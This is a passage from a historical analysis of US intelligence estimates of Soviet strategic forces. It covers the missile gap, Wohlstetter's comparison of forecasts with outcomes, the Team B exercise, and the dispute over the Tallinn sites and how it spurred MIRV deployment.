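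The forecasts stayed high because, as Stoertz wrote in the CIA paper, the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. They had reason to be cautious, since spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country. In February 1960 the agencies also thought that the Soviet ICBM might travel by rail and fire from little more than a concrete slab beside a special track, which would be very hard to find. Army intelligence objected to this reasoning in a footnote to NIE 11-8-60, the August 1960 estimate, whose conclusions are in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. The Army argued that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

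Whether the Army was right depended on how likely the Americans were to notice a site if it existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union had either twelve launch complexes or one, and that American intelligence had a one-in-five chance of confirming any given complex. It would miss all twelve about 7% of the time but a single one 80% of the time, so a failure to confirm any would favour the small force by almost twelve to one. If the chance of confirming each complex was only one in fifty, the ratio would be about 1.25 to one, and the failed search would be very weak evidence. This calculation assumes that the chances of confirming each site were independent. If the same secrecy hid them all, the evidence would be weaker. In June 1961 the agencies admitted that they could not say how much activity they would have detected.

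In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA booklet on the episode, Bird and Bird describe the task as proving a negative and conclude that only full coverage of every potential launch site would have been enough. Proof would have required that, but the agencies were making estimates, and a search of 95 places that confirmed only the test range as a launch site should have lowered their numbers long before the search was complete.

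Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, came close to saying that no number was justified. In an unpublished note of February 1961, he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that his colleagues would have declined to give figures for a less important weapon. They felt they had to give figures for the ICBM because it was the one threat to American security that the United States could not counter. Readers of the estimates saw a figure for each year up to 1963, which could make the board seem more certain than it was.

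### What Moscow could do and what it meant to do

In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no missile gap. He explained that the intelligence agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. To critics, this sounded as though the administration had reduced the threat by redefining it.

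Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles before two committees on 29 January and said the members wanted to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied repeatedly that the new estimate did not depend only on a new yardstick. He argued that, as more evidence came in, CIA analysts had begun to understand the programme the Soviet Union was actually carrying out. He told the senators that 15 of the 21 successful long-range firings had taken place in 1959 and that the testing was orderly. He also acknowledged that the Air Force expected much faster growth, particularly after 1962. The senators were sceptical, and their counsel cross-examined him until the hearing ended.

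Gates's description was clumsy, but an estimate based on capability alone could not have settled the matter. The agencies generally agreed that the Soviet Union had the technology and industry to build even the force the Air Force predicted, so a forecast of what it could build would have been at least that high. Any lower figure had to include a judgment about Soviet intentions. The new approach was weak because the agencies inferred those intentions largely from their own calculations about American targets. By August 1960 they had concluded that these calculations varied too much with the assumptions behind them to give "a reliable basis for estimating Soviet ICBM force goals".

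Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, wanted the agencies to report both the probable size of the Soviet missile force and the largest size compatible with the evidence. His proposal appears as a dissent in the CIA's NIE 11-8-61, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, which the agencies issued in June 1961. They estimated that the Soviet Union probably had 50 to 100 operational launchers. Hilsman put the probable number at 75 to 125 and thought the evidence was compatible with as many as 200. Without that upper figure, a president would not know whether he could safely ignore anything above the probable range. Reporting both figures is a sensible way to separate the likely threat from the worst case, which might otherwise be hidden in the main figure.

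The lower limit would have been more useful in 1961. The agencies said they had reasonably good evidence for two to four launch complexes, and they thought each complex most probably had four or six launchers. That gives 8 to 24 launchers, almost the same as the figure they adopted three months later. They reached their higher figure of 50 to 100 by adding what they believed they had missed, and said they based it mainly on their sense of the programme's tempo and their judgment of how much had escaped detection.

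### How the forecasts followed the budgets

In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast, so they drew up three illustrative programmes and let each member choose among them. They recorded 36 dissenting footnotes. The mid-1961 figures in the table come from the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which a CIA official received the following May.

| Illustrative programme | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 | Supporters |
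|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 400 | Director of the CIA |
| B | 200 | 700 | Air Force |
| C | 50 | 200 | Army and Navy |

The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Defense Secretary's intelligence representative took positions between A and B. Parkinson and Potter find that the footnotes supported the individual services' short-term interests, and Bird and Bird agree that each service knew the projections would affect its share of the defence budget. The Air Force, which operated America's land-based ICBMs as well as its bombers, again gave the highest figures. Its generals also challenged the administration in public, with support from influential senators, including John Kennedy.

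Self-interest does not explain every position. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet it leaned towards the high figures in all three estimates. The Army and Navy had an interest in low figures, but they also had better arguments. In June 1961 they pointed out that the SS-6 was so large and awkward that building many launchers for it would have been a major undertaking, which American intelligence would have noticed. They also noted that the Soviet Union usually built a trial launch site at the test range before or while building sites elsewhere, and that no such site had appeared until 1960. They correctly estimated that "a few" launchers were operational, but thought it prudent to forecast 100 to 200 for mid-1963, which was still above the true figure.

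The Air Force reasoned mainly from Soviet ambition. It believed that Moscow sought world domination, that this required "decisive military superiority", and that the missile force would therefore be large. It also took secrecy as a sign of how much Soviet leaders valued their missiles. It was actively considering about 20 additional areas as possible launch sites, and argued that although some might turn out to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly be found to replace them. An analyst who reasons this way can never lower her estimate, because she treats any site she finds as evidence of a large force and attributes any failure to find sites to good concealment.

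### How the question closed

The U-2 had photographed the Soviet test ranges but not most of the places where ICBMs might be deployed. At the height of the controversy, President Eisenhower had stopped its flights for sixteen months because he feared the diplomatic consequences. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and the flights over Soviet territory ended after that. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had been on his way to photograph several suspected launch areas, including Plesetsk. Parkinson and Potter believe his pictures would have identified launch facilities there and at Yur'ya.

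Corona, the first American programme of reconnaissance satellites, replaced the U-2 flights. In August 1960, after a long run of failures, a Corona satellite returned a capsule of film with more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground. A mission in December photographed Plesetsk, and during 1961 analysts ruled out one suspected site after another.

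Evidence of a new Soviet missile explained why there were so few sites for the SS-6. In October 1960 an ICBM exploded at Tyuratam during preparations for its first test. Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, had died in an air crash, but CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to the test range and gradually worked out what had happened. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was testing a second-generation missile, the SS-7, which was smaller than the SS-6, used storable fuel, and needed far fewer supporting facilities. With the SS-7 on the way, the Soviet government had good reason not to spend heavily on the SS-6.

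The third source was a spy, Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers the following April. According to a report of 16 May 1961, he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when there was practically none. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the state could direct its whole economy to the task. The CIA did not change its estimate on his word alone, which was prudent because a single human source can be mistaken or planted. His account mattered because it agreed with the photographs and the missile tests, and the Soviet Union would have found it hard to falsify all three. When Inlow read the first report, he recognised that three years of urgent collection had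 produced very little evidence of a large programme.

Satellite photographs from June and July 1961 identified two ICBM complexes. In early September a reconvened Hyland panel concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational, and on 21 September the agencies issued NIE 11-8/1-61, which put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. The true number was four. The agencies now believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. In the State Department text of the estimate, two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had previously suspected. The long list of suspected sites had therefore contained many false leads and missed some real ones.

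The same estimate contained a much better forecast, that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963. It had 91. The agencies counted the complexes they could see under construction, allowed for some they had not found, and factored in the 18 months or more that a complex took to complete. Two years earlier they had based their forecast on factories they had only imagined. Launch sites gave early warning, as tankers and runways had in the bomber gap, and they had no plausible civilian purpose.

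The new photographs also supported the forecast of 250 medium-range launchers, which the agencies had reached by much the same method, starting from the number of Western bases within range. The forecast was far too low for the eventual force but about right for mid-1961, as the September estimate was 250 to 300 launchers, most of them facing Europe. Working out a rival's requirements had therefore produced a good short-term forecast for missiles that were easy to deploy, but a very bad one for the first Soviet ICBM, which was hard to deploy. In September the agencies still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. If so, the earlier estimates had been roughly right about the aim but wrong to assume that Moscow would pursue it with the first missile available. When the Soviet force did grow later in the decade, the agencies' forecasts were too low.

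### The American build-up and the blame

The United States was moving ahead while Washington worried about the gap. After the Soviet launches of 1957, it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and it deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably from 1959. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser to the US government, who counted about 40 American Atlas and Titan missiles in 1961 against four Soviet ones. Ellsberg attributes the figure of four to that year's National Intelligence Estimate, but the intelligence agencies estimated 10 to 25 in September.

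The Bulletin argues that the American sprint was unnecessary and that it hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The first point is easier to make in hindsight. Officials in 1958 knew that the Soviet Union had flown an ICBM but could not know that it would deploy so few, and some American programme would have been prudent in any case. But they decided its speed and size while looking at forecasts of several hundred Soviet missiles, so the overestimate wasted money and also made a slower build-up politically very difficult.

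Stoertz defended the agencies in his paper, which he wrote in 1968 for possible use with the incoming administration. He conceded that they had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but maintained that the estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis without causing it. He blamed the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight, which had impressed estimators, politicians and the public, and public comparisons between estimates of Soviet forces and published plans for American ones. The agencies neither made such comparisons nor published their estimates. Stoertz was not a neutral judge, since he had joined the estimating staff in 1956, as he told an interviewer for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He is right that Sputnik would have alarmed Americans without any help from the CIA. But he also acknowledged that both defenders and critics of the administration drew on the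 estimates in public, and the most authoritative Soviet figures in the comparisons that frightened people came from the agencies.

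## The Soviet missile build-up and Team B

American forecasts overestimated the Soviet missile force during the missile gap, but afterwards they underestimated it. The Soviet Union had about 200 operational ICBM launchers in the mid-1960s, and the intelligence agencies expected it to stop at several hundred. A decade later it had 1,601, the limit set by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Garthoff gives both the forecasts and the outcomes.

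| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, whose 1961 figures had been far too high, forecast only 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970 in its 1964 dissent.

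The agencies assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack, and that a few hundred well-protected ones would be enough. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that Moscow did not aim to match the United States in its total number of long-range missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted its missiles mainly for deterrence and was deploying more than 1,000. Expecting Moscow to copy American practice would have produced a more accurate estimate. Instead, the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders held an American theory about how many missiles deterrence requires, which the American government itself did not follow. They also failed to foresee that Moscow would aim about 310 of its ICBMs at targets in Europe and Asia, regions whose importance to the Soviet Union they had underrated before.

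### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In the early 1970s many critics of American defence policy argued that Washington habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and armed against the exaggerated version, which drove Moscow to arm in turn. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist who had written studies for the RAND Corporation, tested the claim that Washington exaggerated. He searched the annual statements that defence secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1972 for every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers. He preferred these to the intelligence estimates because the secretaries gave precise ranges and used them to justify American programmes. The defence secretary had also said that the top of his range was higher than the highest intelligence figure. Wohlstetter left out short-term forecasts that mostly concerned launchers already under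 construction, since those were easy to get right.

He compared the remaining 51 forecasts with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast dates, the last of which was mid-1972. The low end of the range never exceeded the true number, and the middle exceeded it twice. The high end reached it only nine times. The table shows the average ratio of forecast to actual numbers, so 1.00 would be exactly right.

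| Weapon | Number of forecasts | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

These ratios understate the forecasters' errors, because the totals include launchers that American intelligence could already see. If 800 launchers exist or are under construction, a forecast of 1,000 predicts only 200 more. Wohlstetter therefore also compared the increases the secretaries predicted with the actual increases. On average, the Soviet Union added three times as many ICBM launchers as the middle forecast predicted, and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles. The forecasters did not improve with experience.

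Wohlstetter thought the public embarrassment of the missile gap, when officials had overestimated Soviet missile numbers, had encouraged them to underestimate instead. He also thought they had read too much into pauses in Soviet construction. Work might have stopped only because of bad weather, or because a better missile was nearly ready, but commentators repeatedly took a pause as a sign that the programme was "levelling off". Pauses were most likely in winter, when Washington debated its defence budget.

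The 51 forecasts are not 51 separate tests, because they came from a handful of annual statements by two defence secretaries. If one mistaken idea about Soviet aims lay behind most of them, they are closer to a single large error repeated for ten years. But the national estimates erred in the same direction, so Wohlstetter's choice of source did not create the result.

Several critics replied in the journal Foreign Policy, alongside Wohlstetter's second article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that nobody believed the United States overestimated "invariably", and that Wohlstetter had chosen the one measure that suited him. The United States had undercounted Soviet ICBMs, but it had expected them to become accurate, and to carry several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), sooner than they did. It had also assumed in its planning that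 the Soviet Union would defend its major cities with anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) by the early 1970s, but only Moscow got them. These overestimates mattered because American officials used them to justify MIRVs and missile defences of their own.

Halperin and Stone proposed a different pattern, in which American officials were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent a new weapon, then too quick to assume that mass production would follow. When it finally did, they were surprised by how long it lasted. This pattern fits the ICBM well and suggests that whether officials overestimate or underestimate a programme depends partly on how far it has got.

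Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, recalled that one estimate had predicted about 2,000 long-range ABM interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones, but the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 in all. He thought the forecast might still have been reasonable when the agencies made it. The United States prepared warheads to overwhelm the expected defences, and in his account Soviet leaders then dropped plans that no longer made sense. A forecast can therefore turn out wrong because the rival reacted to actions the forecast prompted, so it is unfair to judge forecasters by the outcome alone.

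Wohlstetter thought American officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes correctly. He did not claim that they always underestimated. The evidence supports his view better than either side's slogan. The argument continued 45 years later in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), which contains a letter in which Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, defended them, and a reply in which a critic accused Wohlstetter of cherry-picking.

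### An outside team

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, thought the agencies were still underestimating Soviet progress. It asked for a "competitive analysis", in which independent experts would work from the same secret data as the agencies. William Colby, the director of the CIA, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the agencies drafted their annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces, NIE 11-3/8-76, in the usual way, while three outside teams examined parts of the evidence. Two dealt with technical questions, and the committee found their exchanges with the agencies constructive. The third, on Soviet objectives, is what people usually mean by "Team B".

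Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. The other members were William Van Cleave, a professor; Thomas Wolfe of RAND; and two retired generals, Daniel Graham of the Army and John Vogt of the Air Force. The five advisers included Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, who was then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers had picked people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team was asked to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. It had at most twelve weeks, which it admitted was too little.

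Team B's central charge was that the estimators were mirror-imaging, or projecting American views onto Soviet leaders. Satellites and listening posts supplied plenty of evidence about Soviet weapons but very little about Soviet ideas, so the estimators wrote at length about what Moscow was building and hardly asked why. The team argued that analysts cannot interpret a weapons programme without some view of its purpose, and that if they do not state that view openly, they will unconsciously supply one from their own values. Most Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence, and the estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. Team B thought that Soviet military writings, Russian history and the leaders' speeches to their own people all pointed to a belief that a nuclear war could be fought and won.

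Much of this criticism was right about the forecasts of the 1960s. The agencies had started from an American idea of a sufficient deterrent and predicted too few missiles. But their mistake about Moscow's aim did not show that Team B's alternative was correct.

The team also inferred Soviet intentions from construction. American intelligence had identified more than 700 Soviet facilities hardened against nuclear attack, about half of them for high-level military command. Team B called this "clear evidence" that Moscow wanted the ability to fight a nuclear war and did not accept mutual deterrence. It drew the same conclusion from shelters and evacuation drills, on which it thought the Soviet Union spent the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year. But a government that feared an American first strike would protect its command posts just as one planning to win a nuclear war would, because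 a deterrent works only if somebody survives to order the retaliation. Civilian shelters are somewhat harder to explain by deterrence alone, but a country that had lost millions of people to an invasion might build them out of fear. The likelihood ratio for both kinds of construction was probably not far above one.

Team B answered such objections by complaining that the agencies judged each programme in isolation and so missed the cumulative effect of missiles, bombers, bunkers and shelters. Combining evidence is sound in principle, but a dozen programmes that each fit both explanations do not favour either one, even when taken together.

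Another problem was that Team B, by design, hardly considered American forces. Whether a build-up exceeds the needs of deterrence depends on what the other side could destroy. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972. Team B and others called this increase unprecedented, but the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. The United States then concentrated on fitting several warheads to each missile, and in 1980 it still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

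### Twice the roubles

In 1976 the agencies also sharply raised their estimate of Soviet military spending. According to Team B's report, until 1975 they had put it at 6 to 8% of national output, a share no higher than America's. Evidence then accumulated that this was too low, and a source who had seen the detailed Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a total twice the agencies' estimate for that year. The agencies concluded that their estimates had been too low by about the same factor for the past 10 to 12 years.

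The revision raised the estimated cost of the Soviet forces but left their estimated size unchanged. American analysts had counted the missiles without relying on the budget, then estimated what they cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had counted 100 missiles and priced each at one million roubles. If they then learned that each had really cost two million, their estimate of the total cost would double, but there would still be 100 missiles. The analysts had discovered that Soviet industry was much less efficient at making weapons than they had thought.

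The new figure could support opposite conclusions about intention. Team B took it as proof of commitment, since a government that gives up so much for its armed forces must value them highly. It argued that defence had "an almost absolute first call" on Soviet resources and that civilian needs were unlikely to restrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future. But a heavier burden is harder to keep increasing, so an analyst could equally have predicted a slowdown. Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders had in fact just cut back the rate of military spending when Team B was writing, and did not increase it for the next nine years. The revision showed that Soviet leaders were willing to pay more for their armed forces than Americans had believed, but not what they wanted the weapons for.

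### How the judgments held up

NIE 11-3/8-76, which the agencies completed in December 1976, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking forces that would leave it better placed than the United States if war came, but did not say whether Soviet leaders thought this realistic. The military intelligence services dissented because they believed Soviet leaders thought they could fight a nuclear war and dominate the world afterwards. The State Department dissented in the other direction. It argued that Soviet leaders had no such practical objective, and doubted that they expected any gain over the next ten years that would substantially change their behaviour.

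Team B took a more alarming view than the one in the main text of the estimate. It thought Soviet leaders might well expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. The table compares Team B's main claims and concerns with what Garthoff reports of the outcome.

| Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| About 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, able to reach the United States | 235, which the Soviet Union assigned to targets in Europe and Asia |
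| Moscow might quickly convert mobile SS-20 missiles into ICBMs | It converted none |
| The mobile SS-16 ICBM might become a large programme | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| A mobile ABM system was on the way | None appeared |
| Growing strength would make Moscow bolder | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking radical disarmament |

Team B also overestimated the accuracy of the largest Soviet ICBMs. This fed a fear that these missiles could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack, a danger known as the window of vulnerability. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that this window never existed. He cites projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Garthoff counts 10,700 Soviet strategic warheads in total in 1990, including those on submarines and bombers.

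The official estimates did better than Team B on these points, but Garthoff finds that they generally overstated the Soviet threat from this period on. After the low forecasts of the 1960s, the agencies had returned to overestimating, as Wohlstetter had warned they might.

Soviet leaders' beliefs are harder to establish. In a short estimate of January 1977, summarised in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023), the agencies agreed with Team B that Moscow had not accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that a fixed level of retaliatory force is enough. But Garthoff calls it "demonstrably untrue" that Soviet writings and actions contained no evidence of such thinking. Soviet officers studied how to fight a nuclear war, as American officers did, but Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could count on winning one. In hindsight, the State Department's dissent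 looks more accurate than the other positions.

### For and against Team B

The Senate committee thought outside review was a good idea and accepted that some of Team B's criticisms were valid. It objected that the organisers had "predetermined" the outcome by choosing members from one end of the range of opinion. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Team B was also supposed to produce alternatives to the current estimate but spent much of its effort attacking old ones, and somebody leaked a one-sided version of its conclusions to the press. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate.

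Two other members of the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that a team meant to find out why the estimates had been too low naturally consisted of people who had thought them too low. He suggested that a similar team in 1962 would have recruited sceptics of the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say whose conclusions were correct, although nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is true. Both had a point, since the agencies had been wrong in the same direction for years and their internal dissents had not corrected them. But Moynihan also proposed judging any approach by how well it predicted and explained events, and Team B did poorly by that standard.

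Ten years later, Pipes wrote in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* that American policy had itself moved away from mutual assured destruction. He cited an official who thought he would deserve impeachment if he failed to prepare for victory. Pipes meant this to support the team's understanding of nuclear strategy, but it also weakens the team's main inference. If the United States could plan to win a war without intending to start one, so could the Soviet Union.

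Accounts of the exercise's influence differ. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and says that mirror-imaging and the other faults the team identified still affect American assessments. Garthoff thinks the exercise had little direct effect on the estimates, although it encouraged the military services in their dissents and made some of the CIA's language more cautious. He argues that the agencies needed a more imaginative "Team C", which might have considered whether the Soviet Union was heading for decline.

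### What agencies and leaders look at

Archival research gives some support to Team B's complaint that intelligence agencies dwell on weapons. Yarhi-Milo studied how British and American leaders and intelligence agencies judged their rivals in the years before the Second World War, during the collapse of détente under Carter and at the end of the Cold War under Reagan. She classified their views by whether they saw the rival as expansionist, opportunistic or content with the status quo, and asked what evidence they had relied on.

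She tested three theses. The behaviour thesis holds that observers watch for costly actions other than arming, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining an organisation with binding rules. The capabilities thesis holds that they look mainly at the rival's armed forces, especially large changes in them. Her own selective attention thesis predicts that different observers will find different evidence credible. Intelligence agencies devote most of their collection and analysis to military inventories, become expert in them, and then use them to judge intentions. Leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, especially the impressions they form when they meet the other side's leaders. A missile inventory may be more reliable, but it is abstract and affects them less.

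The selective attention thesis fitted the three cases best. But Yarhi-Milo deliberately left open whether the observers had identified their rivals' true intentions, so the study cannot show that either group used the better evidence.

Selective attention also differs from the Bayesian updating that Zlotnick recommended to CIA analysts. In a Bayesian model, people can start from different beliefs, but strong contrary evidence should make all of them at least a little less confident. Yarhi-Milo argues that some leaders do not change their minds at all. A leader who already distrusts the rival may dismiss even a major concession as a trick or an economic necessity. If she is right, a government that scraps missiles to show it means no harm may influence the other side's analysts but not its president.

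## Sites and goods with two possible uses: three cases

American analysts knew what kind of weapon they were counting in the disputes over bombers and missiles, but in other cases they could not tell what an object was for. In the 1960s they argued over whether new Soviet launch sites were meant to stop aircraft or missiles, and in 2001 and 2002 over whether Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for rockets or for enriching uranium. The sites turned out to be for stopping aircraft and the tubes for rockets, so both alarms were false. Between these two disputes, the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme inside what looked like a civilian drug industry, and Western governments did not grasp its size for about fifteen years.

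### The Tallinn sites

In July 1964 a Corona satellite returned film of two launch sites being built in an unfamiliar pattern, one outside Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and the other near Cherepovets, north of Moscow. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, the Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six launchers. Analysts could see roads, buildings and a fence, but no missiles or electronic equipment had arrived.

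The sites could be for shooting down bombers, a defence the Soviet Union had always spent heavily on, or for shooting down missiles. Soviet engineers had been working on ABMs for years at a test centre in Central Asia and were starting to build an ABM system around Moscow. The location of the new sites suggested a barrier, since they lay under the approach routes to western Russia and nothing nearby seemed to need protecting first. But American bombers and American ICBMs would both take those routes, so the location did little to show which of them the barrier was meant to stop.

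Whether the Tallinn system could stop missiles mattered because of the system's size. The United States could overwhelm the planned Moscow system, which would have had at most 128 interceptors. But the Tallinn system eventually spread to more than 100 locations with at least 18 launchers each, so even a modest ability to stop missiles might have weakened America's power to retaliate.

In December 1964 the agencies saw "persuasive reasons" to connect the sites with missile defence, but they thought it too early to judge, and nobody dissented. They began to disagree when more evidence came in. The CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* describes the same pattern in estimates of Soviet ICBMs, where more data gave analysts more room for different interpretations. The table shows how the agencies later divided, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1965),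 the CIA director's *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson* (1966), and Manteuffel's history.

| Estimate | Air defence more likely | Missile defence more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | CIA, State Department; Navy and National Security Agency with less confidence | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), Army, Air Force |
| 1966 | CIA, State Department, Navy, National Security Agency, Atomic Energy Commission | DIA, Army, Air Force |
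| 1967 | CIA, Navy; DIA with strong doubts | Air Force; Army for sites with support from large radars |
| 1968 | All, though the Army and Air Force still saw some role against missiles | None |
| 1971 | All, without dissent | None |

Much of the early argument was about radar. A missile defence has to track small, very fast warheads, and the CIA thought this required enormous radars that steer their beams electronically, like those the Soviet Union was building near Moscow and in the north-west. The Tallinn sites had smaller radars that turned mechanically, like those of older anti-aircraft systems, and many of the sites were out of range of the large radars. The military agencies answered that a site could still defend targets close to it without help from the large radars. But the CIA pointed out that the sites were too spread out for a short-range defence and would have left too many gaps.

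For a time the missile seemed to support the military agencies' view. In February 1966 CIA analysts found photographs of what looked like a wingless missile with a cluster of boosters, which suggested a weapon built for great speed and height. By August 1967 they had realised that a shadow had misled them and that it was a winged missile seen from a different angle. Wings are useful only inside the atmosphere, where aircraft fly. The analysts had also found no storage for nuclear warheads at any Tallinn site, and most of them believed that an interceptor needed a nuclear warhead to reliably destroy an incoming one.

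These features helped to identify the system's purpose because an air defence system would probably have all of them, while a missile defence would have difficulty working with them. In the 1967 estimate, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, most of the agencies concluded that turning the system into a strategic ABM would require a new missile, a new radar and target data from other systems. The DIA now thought an ABM capability unlikely, but it objected that the main text expressed "a much higher degree of confidence" than the evidence allowed. The Air Force became more inclined to see an ABM capability. It held that the system could probably defend wide areas against missiles even without the large radars, because American intelligence had failed to identify many Soviet radar signals and some of them might provide the guidance.

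With enough unknown signals, an analyst can make almost any theory fit. Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst who worked on Soviet missile defences, criticised similar reasoning in *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*. The paper describes a colleague who designed an imaginary ABM system consistent with a radar at the Soviet test centre, showed mathematically that it would work, and then assumed that the Soviet Union was building it. The exercise could show that such a system was possible, but it did not rule out other uses for the radar.

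The best remaining argument on the military side concerned motive. In 1968 the Army and Air Force asked why Moscow would invest so much in shooting down aircraft when missiles had become the greater threat. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had also found this odd, because the system would work best against fast, high-flying bombers and American B-52s would attack at low altitude. The argument depends on Soviet planners having responded to the American forces of 1968. Manteuffel suggests that they had begun the programme about ten years earlier, when the United States was developing the B-70, a very fast high-altitude bomber that it later cancelled. Weapons take years to develop, so a new system may reflect the threats a state expected when work began. Another explanation, given in the 1968 estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, is that the system was a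 response to American missiles that bombers could launch from a distance.

Institutional interests seem to have mattered again. An unsigned CIA memorandum pointed out that the Army would operate any American missile defence and that the Air Force stood to gain a new ICBM. It also said the Air Force had a better reason to worry, because its missiles would have to get through any defences the Soviet Union built. The CIA was a party to the quarrel, so its account of its opponents' motives deserves some caution.

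Satellites could not quickly settle whether the Tallinn system could stop missiles. According to The Space Review's *Big bird, little bird*, President Johnson was tired of alarming stories about Soviet missile defence and pushed for better evidence, and the agency that ran America's spy satellites put more radar receivers into orbit. These picked up little because the Soviet Union kept its ABM radars switched off most of the time. In June 1970, over drinks during arms talks in Vienna, an American general asked his Soviet counterparts directly. One of them replied that Tallinn was an air defence system and that nearly every component would have to be replaced before it could stop missiles. He had reason to say this even if it were false, but it was almost exactly what the American agencies had concluded in 1967. The system's missile, which Americans named the SA-5, could not intercept ballistic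 missiles. It later went to Libya, Syria and other countries, and NATO obtained some when Germany reunified.

### Planning for the worse reading

By then the United States had acted. The surest way to defeat a missile defence is to send more warheads than it has interceptors, and MIRVs made that affordable. Manteuffel argues that the discovery of the Tallinn sites turned MIRVs from a way of saving money into an urgent programme. In November 1964 officials decided to deploy MIRVs, a few weeks before the agencies said it was too early to judge the sites. The first test flights took place in August 1968, two months before that year's estimate. The Minuteman III, the first land-based missile to carry MIRVs, cost about $12 billion when the annual defence budget was around $50 billion.

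In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, from December 1966, McNamara set out both readings of Tallinn and admitted that American knowledge of Soviet missile defence was sketchy. But he wrote that because the Soviet Union had always been fond of defensive weapons, the United States must plan on the assumption that some kind of ABM system would protect major Soviet cities by the early 1970s. The measures he listed included the Minuteman III, with three warheads each, and faster work on the submarine-launched Poseidon.

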